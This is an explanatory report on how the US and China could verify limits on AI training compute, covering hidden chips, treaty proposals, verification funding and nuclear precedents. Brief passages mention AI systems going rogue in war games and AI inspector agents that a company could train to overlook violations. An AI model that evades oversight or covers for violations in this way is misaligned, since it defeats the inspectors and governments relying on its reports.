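1. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.
3. At that rate they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 days.

The time is inversely proportional to the number of chips and proportional to the threshold. The percentages in the table assume that China has 2 million chips.

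| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (1%) | 42 hours | 17 days | 6 months | nearly 5 years |
| 100,000 (5%) | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 35 days | 11 months |
| 300,000 (15%) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips) | 1 hour | 13 hours | 5 days | 53 days |

These times assume that all the chips are in one place and connected by fast cables. Chips scattered among dozens of dealers, universities and small companies could not work together nearly as well, so the bottom row overstates what China's smuggled chips could do today. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would be easier to use in one building, but that building would draw about 130 megawatts.

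A hidden project could need far less computation than a full training run if it started from a finished model, public or stolen, and only trained it further. MIRI's draft would prohibit such additional training above 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips would reach in three and a half days. The AI Futures team's list of unresolved problems includes the theft of weights and the copying of a strong model's abilities by training on its answers.

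Declared chips could also contribute to a secret training run. Clymer worries that a small secret site might do the part of training that needs fast links while declared chips did most of the remaining work, disguised as ordinary service. Hiding 5% of the stock would then allow more training than those chips could do alone, and the workload checks at declared sites would have to be good enough to prevent this.

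### When less compute buys the same capability

Because algorithms keep improving, an inspectorate could count every chip correctly and still misjudge what the missing ones can do. If better algorithms halve the computation needed each year, then after three years a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.25 × 10²⁵. The 100,000 hidden chips could then produce it in a little over four days instead of 35, or 12,500 chips could produce it in 35 days. If the computation needed instead falls to a third of its previous level each year, about 3,700 chips are enough. The number of chips needed differs by a factor of more than three between these two assumptions, which is nearly as serious as the uncertainty about how many chips smugglers have moved.

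Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Over three years, that improvement and algorithms that halve the computation each year would together cut the power needed to train the same model in 35 days from 130 megawatts to about 4, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection is reliable. Without access to new chips, the hidden project would still need about 16 megawatts, which satellites should be able to detect. Tracking new chips from the factory would therefore also keep hidden sites that rely on older chips large enough to find.

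Each time negotiators lowered the threshold because dangerous models needed less computing power to train, a smaller hidden stock of hardware would matter. Astral Codex Ten expects this to eventually end such agreements. It argues that once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, neither side can be sure that the other has not hidden a few scattered supercomputers.

### What undetected share would matter

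If it takes six months to find a hidden site and stop its work, the regime fails when the hidden chips can reach the threshold in less time than that. At a third of their rated speed, about 190 chips could reach MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, or 0.01% of China's stock. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 1,900 chips (0.1%), 10²⁶ about 19,000 (1%), and 10²⁷ about 190,000 (10%).

If the missing 1.5% is a share of China's own stock, the 98.5% tracing that AI Futures expects would pass this test for a cap at 10²⁷ and narrowly fail it at 10²⁶. If it is a share of the world's 20 million chips, 300,000 chips would be missing, and even a 10²⁷ cap would fail. A regime could respond by setting a higher cap or by detecting violations faster. Finding sites in three months instead of six would double the number of hidden chips it could miss and still pass, though how large a violation to tolerate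 would remain a political choice.

Breaking the cap does not by itself give a project a decisive lead, however. Kokotajlo's team estimates that a project with a tenth of the computing power would go through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for the next factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's claim, based on this reasoning, that a project on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

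That argument holds only while the declared projects keep advancing. Under Plan A, the two governments let declared computing power grow and limit algorithmic progress, because algorithms can leak to a covert project but chips cannot. If they instead froze AI development and switched most chips off, a hidden project of 100,000 chips might be the largest in the world, and no other project would be ahead of it even though its progress would be slow.

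A large stock of permitted chips is also a risk. Tom Davidson, whose critique the AI Futures team cites, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because a government that left the agreement could switch them all to forbidden work at once. Inspectors would see this, but with millions of chips already installed, the other side would have little time to respond.

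## Which roadmaps make limits wait for verification

Few published plans would delay limits until every verification tool is finished, though a government worried about hidden chips might want that. MIRI's draft agreement and the AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop large training runs while engineers were still developing better tools. The documents that put tools first mostly propose research and leave the limit to a later agreement.

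Suppose two governments want to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. They can count chips now, but reliable workload checks won't be available until 2030. They could arrange the ban in four ways.

- Tools first: the ban starts in 2030, once both governments have certified the workload checks. This is a verification gate.
- In parallel: the governments sign now, develop the checks together, and tie certain permissions to certain tools, such as permission to build more data centers.
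- Limits first: the ban starts now. Inspectors enforce it by crude means, such as keeping chips switched off, until better checks replace them.
- Voluntary steps: companies or governments make promises that stop short of a ban and leave verification for the future.

The designs differ most if the workload checks are delayed until 2033. Under the tools-first design, the ban is delayed too. Under the parallel design, only the permissions tied to the checks are delayed. Under the limits-first design, the ban stays in place and the crude methods keep costing money. Voluntary promises include no deadline for the checks.

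### MIRI's agreement restricts first and loosens later

Scher and colleagues at MIRI put the limit before verification. They would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some released models used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally repeat either run. The researchers chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. They would also restrict research on algorithms, since models could otherwise keep improving under the ban.

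Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips from the start, and would first try to determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the member states would develop tamper-resistant functions inside the chips, meant to let owners do more permitted work with fewer inspections. The start of the ban would not depend on those functions being ready.

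Under this plan, chip owners bear the loss if verification tools arrive late. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a company with 20,000 chips that inspectors could not verify would have about $625 million of hardware switched off, giving it a strong reason to help inspectors find a workable check. If limits had to wait for verification, the same company could go on training until the tools arrived.

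Scher and colleagues also think that delay makes verification harder. They expect three obstacles to become more likely with time: AI systems speeding up their own development, chips spreading to more places, and more producers joining the chip supply chain. Their draft would therefore prohibit research that threatens verification. One example would be research on training over slow connections, which would defeat limits on data-center traffic.

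Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. That seems optimistic, because the threshold is so low that about 190 hidden chips could reach it in six months. They admit that the political will is missing, and their full text includes a staged route from present conditions to the final agreement.

A different limits-first plan relies on auditors. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety argue that a US-China slowdown does not need futuristic technology to make it cheat-proof. They propose that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Auditors could start sooner than engineers could install new devices, but they would see the secrets those devices are supposed to protect.

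### Plan A pauses first and makes growth wait

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, and its authors do not claim to be predicting what governments will do. In the scenario, a US-China deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, gives the order of events:

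1. Each country declares its computing power.
2. The whole world pauses new training runs, probably with checks that declared chips are only running finished models.
3. Governments negotiate for a long time.
4. Training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires developers to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

The checks during the pause would resemble the traffic caps, memory wipes and sample reruns that Clymer examined. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

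Once training resumed, companies would publish the activity logs of their training data centers and keep customers' use of finished models private. This would remove much of the secrecy problem, because inspectors could see the training runs they had to judge. They would still have to confirm that the data centers serving customers were not training anything.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to be ready. If work began in January 2027, it would end between the start of 2028 and the start of 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his forecast the technology might arrive too late even if the work stayed on schedule. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the project, names verification as an area where more research is particularly important.

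The authors accept that late tools would make Plan A riskier, slower, more frantic and more expensive, but they would go ahead anyway. So the pause does not wait for finished tools, but the growth that follows it does. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, argues in a supplement that building many more data centers during the deal makes sense only on three conditions:

- rapid growth brings large benefits, chiefly because covert projects are a serious threat;
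- the checks on data centers are reliable;
- each side can count on the new chips being destroyed if the deal collapses.

To meet the last condition, China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. Each country's new chips would then be within its rival's reach, and the owner would destroy them rather than let the rival take them. The paper's case for the extra data centers fails without reliable checks, so in effect growth would have to wait for verification.

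Kokotajlo also worries about the declarations. If smugglers have scattered chips so widely that the Chinese government does not know where they are, it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal, and Washington would suspect a secret project. For a deal, he says, it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

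Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has moved closer to putting limits first. In August he told Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, that he partly regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and leave 20% for research. The government could check compliance by ordering companies to open their records, which is far easier than proving compliance to a rival country. He thinks the rule would slow China as well, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

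A limit might also come before anyone has prepared for it. Kokotajlo says that in about 100 war games his team ran, the players often agreed to something like unplugging both countries' data centers, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. These games are weak evidence of what governments would do, because the people who ran them expect that danger. But two governments that reached such an agreement in a crisis would have to enforce it with whatever checks they had.

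### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

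Evaluators inside a company don't limit what it trains, but they could tell outsiders what it is doing. An industry agreement on pace would need more verification, because each company would want evidence that its competitors were also slowing down. Global cooperation on a limit, the last step in Amodei's list, would need checks that rival governments trusted. If those checks were late, the evaluators could keep working, but global cooperation would probably stall. That wouldn't break the two companies' pledges, which cover only the evaluators.

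The evaluators' work would still be useful preparation. If companies gave them the job logs and let them see the largest training runs, governments would learn how much access such a check needs and what secrets it exposes. Choussat and Khoja's auditors would need the same knowledge. But the companies decide what the evaluators may see, and a rival government has no reason to trust people an American company chose to admit.

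### Research before any limit

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper published on November 24, puts verification tools first but does not make them a condition of a particular limit. Its 12 authors, who include Chinese and Western scholars, ask how the US and China could check each other's commitments on AI safety. They examine how negotiators could turn broad aims into concrete claims that an outsider could check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could research the tools in ways both would trust.

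They want the two countries to understand each other and prepare, because more capable AI systems may call for more ambitious agreements. They say that some of the methods are more developed than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. The two governments can therefore discuss the paper's proposals before either has to accept a limit. Harack and colleagues, whose Oxford scheme would take years to build, also think that research and policy work now can improve later agreements.

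Research that runs ahead of any decision about the limit can produce tools that check the wrong rule. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules while others fit only one. For instance, engineers could build a good test of whether a data center was only running finished models, and then find that negotiators had agreed to let companies train up to a cap. To avoid this, governments have to say what kind of limit they have in mind, but they don't have to sign one first.

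### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it limits | Tools it needs | What comes first | If the tools are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Chip tracking and physical inspection, then on-chip functions | The ban, with inspectors on site | Chips whose use inspectors cannot verify stay off |
| Choussat and Khoja | The pace of AI development | Auditors with full access to companies | Access for the auditors | The plan does not depend on new devices |
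| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | New training at first, then the pace of progress | Declarations and checks that chips only run finished models | Declarations and a pause | The pause is riskier and costs more, and the case for new data centers fails |
| Amodei's three steps | Nothing at first | People inside companies, then checks between rivals | Outside evaluators | The international step probably stalls |
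| Shih and colleagues | No particular limit | Three approaches at different stages of maturity | Research and dialogue | Governments have fewer checks to choose from |

### The doubters

Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, according to Plan A's own verification assessment, many essential systems do not exist. The assessment rates core work on physical inspection, the integrity of reports, large-scale monitoring and protection against side channels as not started or not on track. Side channels are indirect ways for secrets to leak, such as variations in a machine's power use. Despite these gaps, the two countries in the scenario take about three years to go from immature prototypes to inspecting each other and accounting for nearly every chip. Astral Codex Ten's figure of one to two years is hard to reconcile with that assessment, unless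 it covers only a working device and not the hostile testing and installation that a treaty needs.

No one can yet check with confidence what chips compute, so neither a tools-first limit nor the growth phase of Plan A could start immediately. MIRI's agreement depends less on such checks, because its inspectors can keep a chip switched off without knowing how to monitor its work. The agreement would still need them for owners to get much use out of their chips.

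Friedman also argues that better tools would not settle the main dispute. Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and relative power change. Plan A would attract China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but he thinks those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. He also doubts that any system could work without trust, since both sides would have to rely on the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

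He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse, and he supports research on verification. In effect, he prefers the parallel design on a much smaller scale. Plan A would be a possible but distant endpoint.

Gladstone AI, a US company that advises on AI security, reports a bleaker view from arms-control negotiators, who expect no US-China treaty at all. Their experience is more useful for judging the politics of a treaty than the verification devices. If they are right, the two countries will not agree to binding limits under any of the four designs, leaving only domestic rules and voluntary steps.

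### Where the governments stand

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In mid-November, shortly before Trump and Xi were to meet again, VOA reported that the incident channel was not yet operating.

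The two announced measures do not include verification. A government that reports an incident through the channel does not have to prove that it has had no others. The two countries could discuss verification later in the dialogue, but they have not agreed on a limit that inspectors could check.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the announcement, predicted a process that would take at least one to two years and lead to layered, flexible arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. These might include technical exchanges between expert bodies and political oversight by diplomats and security officials. A process of that length starting in September 2026 would run until at least autumn 2027.

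The Asia Society also says that at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military or security bodies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. American responsibilities are also fragmented, though in a different way. A treaty whose limits wait for verification would need an office in each country with the authority to certify the verification tools, and Beijing would first have to choose an agency for that role.

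## Who funds verification research and whether it can go faster

Before the US or Chinese government can certify a verification tool, someone has to pay engineers to build it and security testers to try to break it. A few dozen people do that work today, and neither government has promised to use what they produce. Nuclear verification had far larger budgets and government support, but the money shortened only part of the development time.

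### Who does the work now

Companies build much of the equipment. Amodo is running its recomputation pilot on a rack of H200s, and Lucid Computing is setting up its 18-month hostile test in Europe, but neither gives a budget in its account of the work. Amodo also runs Side Channel Cloud, which gives security researchers access to chips already wired with sensors, and it supplied the H200 and sensing equipment used for the power measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Sharing equipment matters because, according to IFP, a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

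Universities and nonprofits supply most of the designs. The paper by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors from 24 institutions, including Oxford, Stanford and Harvard. IFP's estimate of barely 50 technical people worldwide is a better guide to the size of the effort than the number of institutions, and IFP considers even that estimate optimistic.

Governments have contributed in small ways. The UK agency ARIA commissioned the FlexHEG reports on guarded chips, the UK AI Security Institute took part in a pilot of confidential testing, and a government-funded institute is hosting Lucid's servers and will attack them.

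### The Berkeley workshop

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley for about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls it the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. The workshop took place between autumn 2025 and July 2026, judging by two pieces of evidence: that account mentions a checking tool that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released that autumn, and the AI Futures Project later linked to the account in its verification plan.

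The participants mostly agreed on a first product to build. A data center's owner would declare the work done there, and the other side would check the declarations with add-on devices and a small, closely guarded cluster. The account describes the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". It lists circuit designers, cryptographers, arms control veterans and salespeople, among others, as the people the field lacks. Salespeople are included because selling to commercial customers, such as those who want proof of which model answered them, could build up suppliers before any treaty needs them.

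Cankaya adds that there is no shared view of what to build, a problem that money alone would not fix. He argues that clear goals would also make it easier to hire people and raise funds. The workshop participants disagreed on how far finished tools would change political decisions. Some thought the tools would remove the most common argument for racing, which is that the other side cannot be trusted to stop. Others thought governments currently see more reward than risk in speed and would keep racing anyway.

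### Where the money comes from

The clearest public funding figure comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025. The low end of that range is less than the price of one advanced AI server rack. Longview wanted designs that owners could use within one to five years, so it preferred firmware updates and add-on devices to features that require new chips. It also offered to fund attacks on the resulting designs.

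The same few organizations fund the work and bring the researchers together. Longview helped organize the AViD workshop in May 2026, and *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists introducing researchers to funders as one of the event's goals.

No government program begun in 2026 appears to have treaty verification as its main purpose. The closest American program is AI Forge, from the Defense Department's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* reports that the two agencies asked university researchers to submit ideas by June 22. The program covers how to interpret AI systems, control them and protect them from attack, but that research would not show an inspector what a rival's data center was computing. In August IFP was still urging both agencies to start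 verification programs.

Australia has a similar gap. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, notes that the country's AI Safety Institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, about 7.5 million a year, and no explicit mandate for verification. Another office oversees nuclear and chemical commitments but has no responsibility for AI. The article recommends that the government fund a program that the two offices would plan together.

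IFP proposes a US AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center. It would set targets and deadlines, award grants and share test equipment. Philanthropists could run it alone, but IFP thinks the government should take part because it can persuade rival companies to work together and knows which rules a treaty might contain. China would have no say in the consortium, but IFP also wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

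### What nuclear verification cost

Project Vela, which IFP offers as a model, began in 1959, four years before the 1963 test ban that IFP says it was meant to verify. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), DARPA's predecessor, started it when negotiators still hoped to ban underground tests too. Vela funded seismology, ground instruments that could detect explosions high above the Earth, and satellites. The first pair of satellites went up in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. The seismic branch also equipped a network of about 120 stations around the world, none in the Soviet Union.

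The table gives approximate yearly costs in 2024 US dollars. Vela's seismic branch spent roughly $250 million between 1960 and 1971, or about $2.4 billion at 2024 prices. The AI figure is based on 50 people at an assumed cost of $300,000 each, including equipment.

| Program | Cost per year | Owner | Who had to use or accept the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela, seismic branch, 1960–71 | $200 million | ARPA | Nobody |
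| Nonproliferation research, National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), 2024 | $700 million | US government | No foreign government |
| IAEA safeguards, 2024 | $175 million | The agency's member states | States with safeguards agreements must admit inspectors |
| Test-ban organization, 2024 | $130 million | The treaty's signatories | Signatories share data, but inspections must wait until the treaty is in force |
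| AI verification, 2026 | $15 million | Separate companies, nonprofits and universities | Nobody |

The IAEA and the test-ban organization spend most of their money on running inspections and monitoring stations, so their budgets reflect the cost of operating a verification regime. Vela and the NNSA line are closer comparisons for research, though the NNSA also pays for satellite sensors and nuclear forensics. On these assumptions, Vela's seismic work alone cost about thirteen times as much each year as all AI verification research does now.

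Vela still did not lead to the comprehensive test ban. It improved American monitoring, and the US government used the results as it chose, but the Soviet Union had no part in the research and no reason to accept its conclusions. A well-funded American program on AI verification could have the same problem.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The Group of Scientific Experts took the opposite approach and built a monitoring system that rival governments designed together. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed the group in 1976 at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and Swedish scientists chaired it for the next twenty years. Governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, sent their own seismologists. The group could design a worldwide exchange of seismic data, but only governments could judge whether the exchange would be adequate for verifying a test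 ban.

The group published its first design in 1978, for a network of about 50 stations that would send readings to international data centers. It then tested the idea on a growing scale:

1. In late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a tremor arrived and how strong it was, over the telecommunications network that weather services used.
2. In 1991 stations in 34 countries exchanged full recordings of tremors for six weeks, which tested whether the data centers could handle far more data.
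3. In 1995 the group began running a larger network continuously, with a prototype data center near Washington.

Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The negotiators could build on a seismic network that their own experts had already tried out, and the 1995 trial became the starting point for the treaty's monitoring system. The negotiators still had to add methods those experts had not covered, including detectors for radioactive particles and for sound in the oceans and the air.

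The treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties. The monitoring stations operate anyway and have recorded every North Korean nuclear test. Australia hosts 21 of the system's facilities, the third most of any country. The Lowy Institute article argues that countries without leading AI companies could play a similar part in AI verification, because they have no laboratories of their own to favor. It concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to see Australia as neutral, because it is a US ally.

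Writing in War on the Rocks, Daley sees the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he thinks an AI version cannot take two decades. He proposes short cycles of tests that each country could begin separately or unofficially, with laboratories, chipmakers and cloud companies taking part.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

A much faster precedent involved a dispute over one measurement, the size of Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimated an explosion's size from the strength of its tremors. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

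The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site. Its method, CORRTEX, used a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing showed the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which were less intrusive. At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try both methods at each country's test site.

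Specialists visited each other's test sites in January 1988. On August 17 the United States exploded a device in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it with their own equipment, and on September 14 the Soviet Union did the same in Kazakhstan with Americans present. The two governments signed new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The protocols allowed both kinds of measurement, and the host could fit devices to the visitors' cables to keep the cables from picking up secrets about the bomb.

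The experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion. It could move that fast because CORRTEX already existed and both leaders wanted an answer. Unlike Vela, the experiment was a joint project of the two governments, and each could see whether the other's method worked. Turning the results into binding rules took another 27 months.

Private groups had moved even sooner. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had seismometers running near the Kazakh test site within about six weeks. The council had no authority to verify a treaty, but the project showed that Soviet officials would allow American instruments near the site.

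An AI version could be fairly cheap. Each country could put one rack in a data center, hide some forbidden training in a declared job, and let the other country's engineers check the job. Two racks at IFP's price would cost a little over $6 million. Getting permission for the visits would probably take longer than buying the hardware.

### What more money would shorten

Extra money helps most where several teams can work at once. If a team has a 40% chance of building a prototype that survives a hostile test, and each attempt takes 12 months to build and 6 to attack, it would need 2.5 attempts on average, or 45 months. With three teams working independently, there would be a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one design survived the first round, and the average wait would fall to about 23 months. Real teams would learn from their failures, which would shorten later rounds, but they would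 also share many ideas and use the same Nvidia chips, so a flaw in one design might appear in all three. Three racks would cost about $9 million, close to the most that Longview expected to award in its whole call.

Larger test clusters also save time. Suppose a sensor raises a false alarm once a year on each chip, and engineers want ten alarms to estimate the rate. Lucid's 16 chips would take about 228 days to produce ten alarms, while 1,000 chips would take less than four days. Cankaya thinks this testing has to come before deployment, because otherwise a cheat could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, and accidental faults might look like cheating.

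Longview offered to fund red teams ranging from hired specialists to open competitions. It thinks the attackers should imitate a state that wants to cheat without getting caught. A company with no plan to cheat would not need special hardware to keep it honest, and a state willing to break the rules openly could probably defeat any device. Red teams are hard to expand quickly because few people have the skills and many of them already work for governments.

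Other tasks must be done in sequence, such as designing, producing and replacing chips. A government cannot approve a device whose design is still changing, and inspectors cannot check that a tap is installed correctly until it is in place. Cankaya's draft avoids chip production by using parts already on sale, and he wants deployment to take weeks or months. He also wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $30,000 for a $3 million rack.

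### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a network tap takes 12 months to prototype, 6 to pass a hostile test, 9 for both governments to accept and 12 to install at every declared site. If each stage starts only after the previous one ends, the work takes 39 months, so a program that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of March 2030.

The program could overlap the stages. Attackers could start on finished components three months before the whole prototype was ready. The rival's experts could begin their review four months before the attacks finished, and technicians could start installing five months before the review ended.

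| Stage | Length | Months, in sequence | Months, overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 12 | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Hostile test | 6 | 12–18 | 9–15 |
| Acceptance by both governments | 9 | 18–27 | 11–20 |
| Installation | 12 | 27–39 | 15–27 |

The overlaps save 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 months, and the program finishes at the end of March 2029. But if the rival's experts found a serious flaw in month 19, technicians would already have spent four of their twelve months installing the tap. They might then have to return to a third of the sites. The program could lower the risk of repeat visits by starting with parts that any design would need, such as locked cabinets and cable splitters.

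Both schedules assume that the first design succeeds. If each design has a 40% chance of success, the sequential schedule would average 45 + 9 + 12 = 66 months with one team and about 44 months with three independent teams. On these numbers, paying for rival prototypes saves more time than overlapping the stages, and a program could do both.

Acceptance and installation would still take 21 months, one after the other. More technicians would speed up installation if the suppliers could keep up. Acceptance depends mostly on how soon the rival's experts join the project, and Vela's experts did not join at all.

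### Whether AI could speed up the research

AI systems could probably shorten the work that researchers can do in software and score automatically. IFP reports a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. This was one company's test of its own models against two people, but some verification problems can also be worked on in software and scored automatically. The paper on supply current cites a set of H200 recordings in which training episodes are hidden among declared customer work, and an AI system could try thousands of ways to find them. IFP thinks that recognizing workloads from such data and speeding up cryptographic proofs are specific enough problems for prize competitions.

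AI could also help with inspections. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct AI agents to search a company's job logs and messages for possible violations. The agents might come from outside or belong to the company, which could train them to overlook violations. IFP describes a trusted AI inspector that would read a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and have its memory erased. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, which is much the same problem as trusting a chip that the other side made.

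In the 39-month schedule, AI would save nine months if it halved the time for prototypes and hostile tests. Even if it finished both stages instantly, acceptance and installation would still take 21 months. AI might help experts review a design, but a government would be unlikely to accept a rival's device based only on an AI system's assessment, and someone would still have to attach the tap to the cable.

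The same systems would also help cheaters, who could use them to look for training methods that need little communication between chips, forge power readings, or hide forbidden work among customers' requests. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on copies of the equipment and use only those that work reliably. Scher warns that published research on verification could guide evaders, who could now have AI agents study it.

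Inspectors would have some advantages, because they need to catch only one violation, while a cheat has to get past every layer of checks every time. In Cankaya's design, the data center's owner also keeps the original records and inspectors hold fingerprints of them. Inspectors could therefore examine old records with newer AI, so a cheat would have to fool future analysis as well as today's. Daley's warning about stored compliance data applies here too, although the fingerprints would reveal much less to a rival.

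Before the devices were installed, AI would help both designers and attackers find flaws, and the designers would benefit as long as they found them first. Once installation began, AI would probably help the attackers more, because devices at thousands of sites are slower to change than attack software. The exception would be if engineers could update the devices without a visit, but remote updates would give attackers another way in. The developers with the strongest AI systems are also the companies that a limit would bind, so each government would want to do this work on a model it controlled.

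## Limits that cruder verification could support now

Governments could limit AI before engineers finish these tools by choosing limits that inspectors can already check. Weaker checks require blunter limits, which is why David (in Somerville), in his December review, expected that a training pause today would probably mean shutting down data centers. He also thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if better tools were closer to ready, so that the data centers could restart.

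Inspectors can enforce a limit only if they can tell permitted work from forbidden work. If they can't, negotiators have to ban both or allow both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. But the inspector can easily tell whether the computer is on.

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a company that uses 66% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable. Inspectors who cannot tell that research apart from other work can stop it only by switching off the other 34% too.

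### Six limits, from bluntest to finest

The table ranks six limits by how much inspectors must know about what the chips do. Ranking them by how much they disrupt users would give a different order. Inspectors could verify a halt to chip production without knowing what any chip computes, yet the halt would disrupt existing users much less than switching off their data centers.

| Limit | Check available now | Legitimate use lost | Violation missed |
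|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | Observers at the few advanced factories | Growth in AI services, and perhaps other products | Training on existing chips |
| Sites switched off | Heat seen from space, power meters, inspectors | Every AI service at those sites | Hidden sites, and a few chips running at a site that looks idle |
| Chips gathered at monitored sites | Counts, seals and cameras | Local control, and some privacy | Forbidden work on declared chips |
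| Fast links between racks removed | Inspection of the cabling | Large training runs, and scientific work spread over many racks | Training that fits in one rack or needs little communication |
| Cap on very large runs | Counts of connected chips, company records | The largest runs, and some smaller ones | Runs that a company splits up or disguises |
| Rules on particular uses | Tests of models, company records | Only the forbidden use | Most deliberate violations |

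#### No new chips

A halt to AI chip production would require watching only a few companies. *Building the pause button*, from the campaign group PauseAI, lists several, including ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits, Zeiss, which makes the optics for those machines, and the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SMIC. Observers could tell whether a factory was running, but it would be harder to tell what it was making, because the same lines also make phone processors. They might do better to watch the later step that joins AI chips to fast memory.

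The halt would leave existing chips free to train new models, and about 1% of them could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP within six months.

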